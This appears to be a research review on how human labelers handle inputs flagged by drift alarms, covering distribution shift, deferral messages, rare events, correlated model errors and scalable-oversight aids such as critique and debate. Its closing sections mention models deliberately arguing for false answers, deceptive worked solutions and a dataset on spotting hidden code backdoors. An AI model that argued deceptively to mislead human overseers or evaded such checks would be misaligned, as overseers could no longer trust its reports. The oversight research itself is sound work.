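A labeler working through a flagged queue faces conditions that most experiments on assistance leave out. The inputs may differ from the model's training data, the labeler usually knows that an alarm flagged them, and the most important cases may be rare. Researchers have studied these conditions separately. Their experiments don't test critiques or debates, but they show how people judge such inputs.

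### Whether people notice a shift

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) created shifts by training models on only part of a dataset. In two tasks, people read a defendant's profile and predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, or reoffend within two years. The researchers trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 in one task and 26 in the other, so younger defendants were the shifted inputs. In another task, people read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The researchers trained that model only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

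All of this is virtual drift, because only the mix of inputs changes. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) call it *covariate shift* and ask how it affects people's reliance on a model.

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 online workers for each task, and each worker judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases. Some saw the model's prediction with the features behind it highlighted, while others had no help during the test. The models were linear classifiers, simple even for 2021, so the study remains of interest for how the workers behaved.

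A shift that lowers a model's accuracy can lower people's accuracy too. On the pretrial task, the model's accuracy fell from 68.4% on familiar cases to 55.0% on shifted ones, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of people working alone fell from 60.9% to 55.9%. The reoffending task gave similar results. On biographies, the model's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 76.6% while people's rose from 63.5% to 68.4%, still well below the model's.

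The evidence that people notice a shift by themselves is weak. People agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on shifted defendants than on familiar ones, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognized that the model was less reliable there. However, on the pretrial task agreement also fell significantly among people who never saw the model's predictions during the test, so they can't have been reacting to them. Their own judgments differed more from the model's on young defendants. On the reoffending task, the drop was significant in all three conditions without predictions but in only one of the three with them, the opposite of what we'd expect if people had noticed the shift. On biographies, agreement was slightly higher for shifted inputs, perhaps because a short text gave people too little information.

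Seeing the model's predictions made no significant difference to people's accuracy on either defendant task. It generally raised their accuracy on both familiar and shifted biographies, although they still did worse than the model alone. It also made them significantly more likely to repeat the model's mistakes on shifted biographies. Accuracy there still rose despite this over-reliance because the model was right on more than three quarters of them.

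Some participants could also change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change. This did not make them more accurate, or less likely to follow a wrong prediction, than people who saw a fixed explanation. It did make them more likely to call the help useful on the defendant tasks, so labelers' opinions of a tool are weak evidence of its effect on their labels.

### Warnings about unusual inputs

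An alarm can alert people to a shift they don't notice. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested something close to this with numerical predictions. People adjusted an algorithm's predictions, which needed larger adjustments on outliers (inputs unlike its training data) than on familiar inputs. People who saw a mixture of both made adjustments that were too similar in size.

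Suppose an algorithm's predictions are 2 units too high on familiar inputs and 20 units too high on outliers. Someone who subtracts 10 every time will be 8 units too low on the familiar inputs and 10 units too high on the outliers. In the experiment, people who saw a mixture of inputs were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind.

A warning on outliers reduced this distance by 35% on average, and a notice on familiar inputs reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%. In a further experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements*, the notices still worked when some inputs lay only slightly outside the range of the training data.

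This is encouraging for drift alarms, because the flag alone improved people's judgments. But the flag was unusually informative, since outliers needed larger adjustments. When most flags in a queue are false alarms, a labeler who distrusts the classifier on every flagged input will overrule many correct labels.

A labeler may also heed a warning without knowing the right label. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, studied detectors for medical classifiers, including one based on Mahalanobis distance. Like many at the time, the classifiers were fragile. One that sorted lung sounds fell from 78.5% to 2.1% accuracy on recordings from a different collection, and one for skin lesions classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Park and colleagues turned the detector's output into a confidence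 score, and participants disregarded results that scored low. That protects a patient from a meaningless diagnosis, but a labeler who disregards the classifier still has to work out the right label.

Teaching people about a model's general weaknesses seems to work less well than warning them about particular inputs. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a model. Some of them first practiced finding faults in the advice on eight reviews, half of which came with wrong advice. The practice was meant to teach them when to trust the model, but they relied on it less overall, possibly because they had seen its mistakes early. The reviews weren't shifted, but a labeler who sees only flagged inputs might likewise form too low an opinion of the classifier, since its mistakes are concentrated in those inputs.

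### Telling people that the model deferred

When a model passes an input to a person, the designer must choose what to display with it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared four options using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Wind or heat can also trigger these cameras, so the task was to decide whether a photograph showed an animal.

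Bondi and colleagues tested people on 80 photographs, all of which the model had deferred on, and chose them so that the model's prediction was right on exactly half. Each of the 198 people judged 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both the note and the prediction.

Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with only the note. The published averages imply about 59% with both the note and the prediction, and about 57% with only the prediction. The note contained no information about animals, but Bondi and colleagues think people inferred from it that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

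The predictions did harm because the wrong ones had more influence than the right ones. Compared with no message, seeing only a prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already agreed with most of the right predictions, so those predictions could change fewer answers.

These two figures also show when it would be worth displaying the prediction. If the model is right on a share a of the deferred photographs, the gain equals the loss when

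5.1a = 8.7(1 − a), so a ≈ 63%.

The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred on, including those not in the test, so showing its predictions would have done slight harm. The break-even point will differ for other material, but the calculation suggests hiding the classifier's label in a queue where it is often wrong, though perhaps not in one full of false alarms.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that a deferral message can also introduce errors. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to decide whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of these, or none.

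The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with a model that scored each cause. About half of them saw every score. For the rest, the message "the model defers to you" replaced all the wrong scores and a few correct ones. These were the results for the causes with scores that the system would hide:

- Working alone, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time.
- With the scores visible, they were right 50% of the time.
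- With the deferral message, they were right 55% of the time, which is not significantly different from working alone.

The message changed which errors clinicians made. When the model deferred, they did not treat 42% of the causes that were present, compared with 31% when they worked alone (p < 0.05). The rate of unnecessary treatment was about the same, at 41% with deferral and 40% alone. Clinicians always saw the cases without the model first, so tiredness may have contributed to the extra misses.

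Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean that the cause was absent, although each had confirmed on screen that it didn't. The scores still visible for the other causes may also have drawn the clinicians' attention to those causes. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the miss rate rose by 2 points when the model deferred, compared with 13 points among the others. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

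The results probably differ because of what else was on the screen. Bondi and colleagues asked a single yes-or-no question, so a deferral left no other prediction to see. A labeling form often has several categories. If the classifier marks a trade log "contains personal data" and "not fraud" but shows "deferred" next to "financial advice," the labeler may search less carefully for advice. Having labelers answer before they see any of the classifier's labels, as suggested earlier for confirmation bias, might also help here.

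Jabbour and colleagues also used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so about 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. An operator who hid the classifier's label whenever a drift alarm fired would hide many more correct labels.

### When true cases are rare

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied it in people who classified white blood cells as cancerous (blasts) or healthy.

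They first reanalyzed an experiment with university students. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51% of those images. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because voting increases errors when the typical voter is wrong more often than right. When 25% of the images showed blasts, voting reduced misses, as it usually does.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. One third of the images had known answers. Labelers got feedback on these, and their results on them determined their ranking. The remaining images stood for the company's real work, and 20% of them showed blasts. The 290 participants worked in four groups, which differed in two ways:

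- Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback.
- Labelers either answered yes or no or gave a probability that the image showed a blast.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40% of the blasts in the real work, whether they gave yes/no answers or probabilities. Balanced feedback lowered their misses and raised their false alarms, bringing the two error rates much closer together. So labelers' expectations came partly from the feedback images, which a company can choose even when it can't control what arrives in the queue.

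Asking for probabilities helped once Epping and colleagues combined nine judgments per image. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, majority votes missed 28% of the blasts, and averaged probabilities missed considerably fewer. Someone who thinks a blast is 45% likely and someone who thinks it is 5% likely would both answer no to a yes-or-no question, but averaging their probabilities takes the difference into account.

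The largest improvement came from recalibration, which corrects probabilities that are consistently too low or too high. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to estimate α and β in

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. They applied this to each person's answers, averaged the results, and then applied it again to the averages.

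The first correction alone raised individuals' miss rate to about 58%, and averages of nine corrected answers still missed about 55% of the blasts. After the second correction, the averages missed about 9% of the blasts and gave false alarms on about 3% of the other images. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, that is about 18 misses and 24 false alarms. Majority votes would miss about 56 blasts but give fewer false alarms.

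A likely reason is that averaging doesn't add up separate pieces of evidence. Suppose nine people each see a different faint sign of a blast, and each correctly raises the probability from 20% to 40%. Together, the nine signs would make a blast almost certain, but the average is still 40% and counts as "no." In one set of averages from the experiment, about three quarters of the images with values around 36% did show blasts. With α = 3 and β = 2.8, for example, the second correction turns 36% into 75% and 10% into 2%, so it catches the missed blasts without adding many false alarms.

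The errors also carried over to retrained models. Image classifiers trained on the majority votes missed 24% of the blasts in new images. Among classifiers trained with 20% blasts in the feedback, those trained on the twice-corrected averages missed the fewest. A company that retrains its classifier on labels from a flagged queue could therefore train it to repeat the labelers' misses.

The published error bars come from resampling the same judgments, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other people or other images. Recalibration requires examples similar to the real work whose correct labels are known. A company working with trade logs would first have to pay experts to label a sample, because α and β estimated on old chat messages might be wrong for trade logs.

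Inputs that the classifier labeled wrongly may be rare in a flagged queue. In the earlier base-rate example, as little as 14% of the queue had drifted. Labelers who confirm one proposed label after another could start to miss the wrong ones, as the students missed blasts. This is an extrapolation, since the people judging blood cells saw no proposed labels.

### How the conditions might combine

Each of these experiments reproduces part of a flagged queue.

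| Study | What varied | Who judged | Effect on accuracy | Similar feature of a drift queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Familiar or shifted inputs | Online workers | Unaided accuracy about 5 points lower on shifted defendants, 5 points higher on shifted biographies | Inputs unlike the training data |
| DiSorbo and colleagues | Warnings on outliers | Online participants | 35% closer to the best prediction | A visible alarm |
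| Bondi and colleagues | A note that the model deferred | Online participants | 61.9%, compared with 58.4% without the note | A single question passed to a person |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Deferral messages in place of mostly wrong predictions | Clinicians | 55%, compared with 62% alone and 50% with the predictions | A form with some labels withheld |
| Epping and colleagues | Feedback, answer format and recalibration | Users of a labeling platform | Misses down from 28% to about 9% with recalibrated probabilities | Rare true cases |

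A real queue would often have several of these features at once, and their effects may not simply add up. Rare true cases and partial deferral both led people to miss things that were there, so labelers could miss many of the inputs that a queue with both is meant to find. A deferral note might also stop working once labelers see it on every input, because it would no longer mark the difficult ones. A company could check for both problems by planting trade logs with known advice in the queue and comparing how many of them labelers catch with and without the note, early in the week and at the end.

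## Whether the gains carry over to drift alarms

No published study seems to have tested critique or debate on inputs that set off a drift alarm. Some forms of help made people more accurate at checking facts, court filings and claims about stories hidden from them. Whether the same help would improve labels on flagged inputs depends on how closely those experiments resemble that labeling task.

The closest work is on malware. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) describes DREAM, a system that detects apps unlike those its classifier learned from and explains to a security analyst how their behavior differs. The analyst can correct both the label and the explanation. DREAM helps with flagged inputs by explaining why an app looks new, but it doesn't argue about whether a proposed label is right. Research on pairing classifiers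 with language models has a similar gap. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) points out that earlier studies of the errors made by the two kinds of model did not cover shifted inputs.

### When help pays

Help from a model often raises people's accuracy where the model is right and lowers it where the model is wrong. Call the gain g and the loss l, both in percentage points, and let a be the share of inputs on which the assistant is right. Then

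change in accuracy = a·g − (1 − a)·l,

which is positive only if a is greater than l / (g + l). The experiments on assistance give these break-even points:

| Help | Gain where the model is right (g) | Loss where it is wrong (l) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 7.3 | 16.1 | 69% |
| A prediction (Bondi and colleagues) | 5.1 | 8.7 | 63% |
| Subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | 11.5 | 14.4 | 56% |
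| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | 14.7 | about 16.5 | about 53% |

As expected, the formula reproduces the overall changes in Shi and colleagues' study. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, slightly too few for candidate answers to help, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Gemini was right on 63.4%, which was enough for subtasks to help, and accuracy rose by 2.0 points.

Help can raise accuracy across a whole queue while lowering it on the drifted inputs, which matter most. In the earlier example of a queue with 670 inputs, 27% had drifted. If the assistant is right on 90% of the false alarms and 40% of the drifted inputs, or 77% overall, candidate answers would raise accuracy across the queue by 1.8 points. Accuracy would rise by 5.0 points on the false alarms, where the classifier's label was already right, but fall by 6.7 points on the drifted inputs.

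This calculation assumes that g and l stay the same on new material, but they may not. If labelers working alone get only 20% of some inputs right, wrong suggestions can lower their accuracy by at most 20 points, and may not lower it at all. This may be why Xu and colleagues found no loss on the questions their model got wrong, where unaided people were right only 19.3% of the time. With no loss, there is no break-even point, and help is worthwhile however bad the assistant is. Help is therefore least risky on inputs that labelers can hardly judge alone, and most risky on inputs that they can judge but the assistant can't.

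The form of help matters too. Quotations without a verdict caused no loss in Jain and colleagues' fact-checks, but their benefit nearly disappeared once people had practiced. The figures from Shi and colleagues are approximate because it is unclear whether the researchers assigned people to conditions at random.

### Whether the assistant makes the classifier's mistakes

The assistant's accuracy on drifted inputs depends on how much its errors overlap with the classifier's. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this overlap on ordinary material. They tested two "decision models," which work like classifiers and return only a probability for each permitted answer, and three language models that reason before answering. All five graded the same texts, such as essays and dialogues, against written criteria, with human ratings as the correct labels.

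For each decision model, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets of texts and compared them with the language models' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts on errors by the decision model Jev, 242 (96.0%) matched its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, 86.5% matched, compared with an expected 48%. With more expensive language models from the same companies, the matches were 94.8% and 79.8%. An assistant that checks a classifier's confident "not advice" label might similarly agree with it most of the time, whether or not the label is correct.

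Some of these may not be errors. Among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though this explanation fits Jev better than the Decider. Labelers could easily run into the same problem. If the guide to "financial advice" doesn't mention trades, the classifier and the assistant may make the same wrong assumption about them.

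Language models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Using a model as the answer key therefore overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. A company that used its assistant to estimate its classifier's accuracy on trade logs would probably get too high a figure.

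The overlap in errors varies a great deal between pairs of models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies were each 91 to 93% accurate at picking the better of two responses, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07.

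These two correlations have very different consequences for a labeler. Suppose the classifier and the assistant are each wrong on 20% of a queue and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Both are then wrong on

0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8 × ρ

of the queue. If ρ is 0.07, the assistant is right on 74% of the inputs the classifier gets wrong, which is above every break-even point in the table. If ρ is 0.56, it is right on only 35% of them, which is below every one.

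Nobody seems to have measured this correlation on drifted inputs. It could be low, because classifiers often fail by relying on shortcuts, such as the word "should," that an assistant with the labeling guide would probably not need. It could also be high, especially if a language model labeled some of the classifier's training data, as one did for the Decider.

In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. This greater independence gives human labelers an advantage, but an assistant that draws them toward its own answers reduces it.

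### Confident mistakes

Experiments on deferred cases use inputs on which a model has low confidence, but many drifted inputs don't produce low confidence. Li and colleagues showed this with both images and text. In the text experiment, they gave sentence pairs from two other datasets to a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A confidence threshold that passed 95% of the familiar pairs also passed more than 90% of the unfamiliar ones, so a low-confidence alarm would have sent few of the unfamiliar pairs to a labeler.

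So the experiments on deferred cases mostly show what to expect from a low-confidence alarm, which will send labelers many borderline chat messages. An alarm based on distance or on disagreement between models would catch more inputs that the classifier labeled confidently but wrongly. Labelers might need less help with those, since people sometimes find a model's confident mistakes obvious. Assistance might also do more harm there because, as Shi and colleagues note, explanations mislead people most when the model is confidently wrong. They call for tests of assistance on these mistakes.

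McAleese and colleagues' recheck of "flawless" answers comes closest to testing whether the gains carry over to drift alarms, because everyone involved had already accepted the answers. However, no comparison group reviewed the same answers without critiques.

### Inputs without a settled label

Almost every experiment on these aids assumes that each question has a correct answer, but even experts can't always supply one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked clinicians to answer 319 multiple-choice medical questions, most of which GPT-4 had gotten wrong. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Each agreed with the official answer only 51 to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither of the two clinicians who answered chose it. The clinicians or the official answers may have been wrong, or British and American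 medical practice may differ.

In another part of the project, experts reviewed 113 questions that each offered two answers. On 18 questions about the constructed language Lojban, one reviewer thought neither answer was correct. On two questions about surgery, a reviewer thought an unlisted answer would have been better. A labeler who sees the log of two agents trading computing credits has the same problem if the form offers only "advice" and "not advice."

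A form with only two choices also hides disagreements about the definition. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that such a form can lose information even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers mark the silent fund purchase "advice." Perhaps 60 are sure that it is and 40 are sure that it isn't, or perhaps all 100 think the guide allows both labels and 60 happened to pick "advice." The totals are the same, but the first case would call for a ruling on a real dispute and the second for a clearer guide. Letting labelers mark every label they find acceptable would distinguish the two cases.

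Debates with assigned answers make this worse. When one debater must argue for "advice" and the other for "not advice," neither has a reason to point out that the category doesn't fit. The labeler sees two confident arguments and may conclude that one must be right. Adding a debater for "does not apply" would help, although someone has to think of that possibility before the debate begins. A critic that chooses its own position, like the one in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, could raise the problem without anyone planning for it.

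A label of "does not apply" has limited use for retraining. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else that contained only cups and skyscrapers. The classifier could place bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the third class, but it couldn't reliably place hamsters and mice there. Similarly, labels on credit-trading logs might help a classifier set aside other trades between machines but not the next new kind of log.

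### Matching the help to the input

Labelers need the least help with false alarms, because the classifier's label is right, the assistant probably agrees with it, and the labeler only has to confirm it. The main risk is that a critic reports a fault that doesn't exist and the labeler changes a correct label in response. A critic that is allowed to agree is therefore better than one that must object. In the model pairs that benefited from Elasky and colleagues' critic, the judges rejected correct solutions about as often with the critic as without it. Human labelers may be easier to mislead, since McAleese and colleagues' contractors invented more faults when they had a critic's comments.

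The gains are most likely to carry over for hard inputs with a definite answer. A labeler with a 300-step log has much the same problem as reviewers with 55 pages of court filings, and those reviewers were faster and more accurate with an assistant that found the relevant passages. Quotations from the log are the safest form of help. A critique that points to the relevant step would probably help too, and a debate might if the log is too long to read. However, the assistant can quote that step only if it recognizes it as possible advice. If it doesn't, the labeler will see only harmless quotations and may stop looking. A second model assigned to argue for the label "advice" would offer some protection, unless both models overlook the same step.

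When the definition doesn't settle an input, arguments for both labels could help whoever owns the definition. For the silent fund purchase, one model might argue that the customer relied on the agent's choice just as she would have relied on a recommendation, and the other that the agent never told her what to do. Together, they show which question the guide has to answer. Some evidence suggests that the resulting rule would help labelers. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) reports that online workers did worst on ambiguous items and that adding well-chosen ambiguous examples to their instructions improved their labels. But *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites work in which better guidelines alone did not resolve ambiguous cases. No experiment discussed here tests whether model-written arguments lead to better rules.

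When the labeling guide is vague, each debater can argue from whichever reading supports its answer, so labelers who have to pick a label should probably not see the debaters' arguments.

When the concept no longer applies, the labeler most needs a way to say so. An explanation like DREAM's, such as that no customer appears anywhere in the log, seems more useful than an argument for either label. The form could also include an "unsure" option. According to *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016), earlier experiments found that this improves label quality. But a company has to pay labelers for "unsure" answers too, or they will guess, so the same budget buys fewer labels.

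Since labelers don't know in advance which kind of input they have, a company could offer help in stages:

1. The labeler chooses a label, "does not apply" or "unsure" before seeing any model's opinion.
2. The tool shows quotations from the input, and the labeler may change the answer.
3. If the answer differs from the classifier's label, a critic comments on both.
4. If the labeler still disagrees with the classifier or is unsure, an expert or the owner of the definition decides.

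This sequence would take longer than looking at each input once, and it would miss cases where the labeler and the classifier make the same mistake. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, though some evidence supports parts of it.

### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would use inputs that real alarms had flagged. Experts would label them with no time limit and record which of the four kinds each one is. The researchers would then assign labelers at random to one of these conditions:

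- no help;
- quotations from the input, chosen by the assistant, without a verdict;
- a critique of the classifier's label, from a critic that may agree with it;
- a debate with one debater for each possible answer, including "does not apply."

Every form should include "does not apply," and the researchers should count that answer as correct whenever the experts chose it. They should also record the assistant's verdict on every input, even in conditions where labelers don't see it, so they can report separate results for the inputs the assistant gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

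A critique reveals the classifier's label, which could by itself affect people's judgments. Recchia and colleagues stress how hard it is to help people who can already see the output of a model that is usually right. The condition without help therefore needs two versions, one that shows the classifier's label and one that doesn't. Comparing critique with the version that shows the label would measure what the criticism adds.

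The test has to be fairly large. To detect a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgments. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 70% to 75%, n is about 1,250. If the researchers compare three forms of help with no help and correct for making three comparisons, they need about 1,660 in each condition.

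Several people's judgments of the same input aren't independent, because a confusing log confuses most of them. Hossain and colleagues measured this effect in model judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a significant result that disappeared when they counted each item once.

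The same correction applies to people. If m people judge each input and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments. With five people per input and a correlation of 0.2, for example, the factor is 1.8, and each condition needs 2,250 judgments of 450 inputs. All conditions can use the same 450 inputs, so the experts don't have to label a new set for each.

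However, if only 27% of the queue has drifted, 450 inputs would include about 120 drifted ones. The researchers should deliberately include more of these, since they are the reason for the test. Separate results also need larger samples. If the assistant is wrong on 30% of inputs, 1,250 independent judgments include 375 on its mistakes. That is enough to detect a loss of about ten points on those mistakes, like those in Shi and colleagues' study, but not a loss of five.

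The inputs should also appear in random order, because if every labeler saw the drifted ones last, fatigue could look like an effect of drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a large collection of image labels from online workers and found 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. Everyone could finish by labeling a few inputs without help, which would show whether help teaches people something they can use later. Carro and colleagues' experiment was too small to answer that question.

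A much smaller pilot could show whether the full test is worth running. If experts label 200 drifted inputs, the company can estimate the assistant's accuracy on them to within about seven percentage points and compare it with the break-even points. Elasky and colleagues similarly suggest checking, before using a critic, whether it judges better than the labelers do alone and whether the labelers verify what it says. An assistant that is right on 40% of drifted inputs would probably judge no better than the labelers do alone, and the company could save the cost of the larger experiment.

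### Datasets and measures that already exist

Recchia and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws* could supply material for a first version of the test. It has five datasets in which experts checked worked solutions or arguments, and most of them also record what is wrong:

| Material | Size | What the experts checked |
|---|---|---|
| University-level mathematics and science | 95 problems | The step with the planted error |
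| Medical exam questions | 319 questions, 222 of them reliable | Faults in GPT-4's answers |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | 452 arguments | Every sentence |
| Graduate-level science | 191 questions | The first wrong step in a deceptive solution |
| Programming problems | 648 problems | Whether the code works, and faults in arguments about it |

These records can show whether a labeler rejected an answer for the right reason. Models that were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones sometimes differed a lot in how well they named the flaw. A critique might similarly help labelers by making them suspicious without showing them the real problem.

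Researchers could also use the sentence-by-sentence reviews to simulate drift, by training a classifier to find flawed sentences in arguments about surgery and then giving it arguments about Lojban. This would be virtual drift, because the subject matter would change while "correct" and "flawed" kept their meaning. The experts' disagreements would provide some unsettled cases, but nothing in the collection resembles a category that no longer applies.

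Many of the errors are also artificial, because models were asked to introduce them. And the models of early 2025 already matched or beat the experts on most of the datasets, so today's best models might make too few mistakes on them to test over-reliance. Shi and colleagues had the same difficulty when they reviewed more than 40 datasets for their study. On one that tests whether a model can spot hidden backdoors in code, their screening model was right 95.8% of the time. The datasets they chose could be an alternative, but they haven't released the human ratings.

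For comparing forms of help, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using the judge's accuracy. A judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will be very accurate without providing any oversight. They propose the *agent score difference* instead:

ASD = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false).

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after a model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after a model argues for that one. The two come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. If p_true − p_false is positive, a model does better by telling the truth.

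This measure separates the two hypothetical labelers, Ana and Ben, who were both right 86% of the time. Ana accepts the assistant's answer on 90% of the items it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. Treating these shares as probabilities gives her a score of ln(0.9) − ln(0.5) = 0.59. Ben accepts the answer 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so his score is 0, and an assistant would gain nothing by being honest with him.

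Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems, using a weak model as judge and advisers that had a calculator. Debate scored higher than every other method they tried, while consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer alone. Their method relies on models that argue for a false answer when told to, and such models may not behave like one that is trying to deceive.

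The agent score difference would be useful in the proposed test, but it can't replace accuracy on the experts' labels. It measures whether labelers reward honesty, and an honest assistant can still be wrong about a trade log. It also allows only two possible answers, so researchers would have to extend it to score "does not apply."
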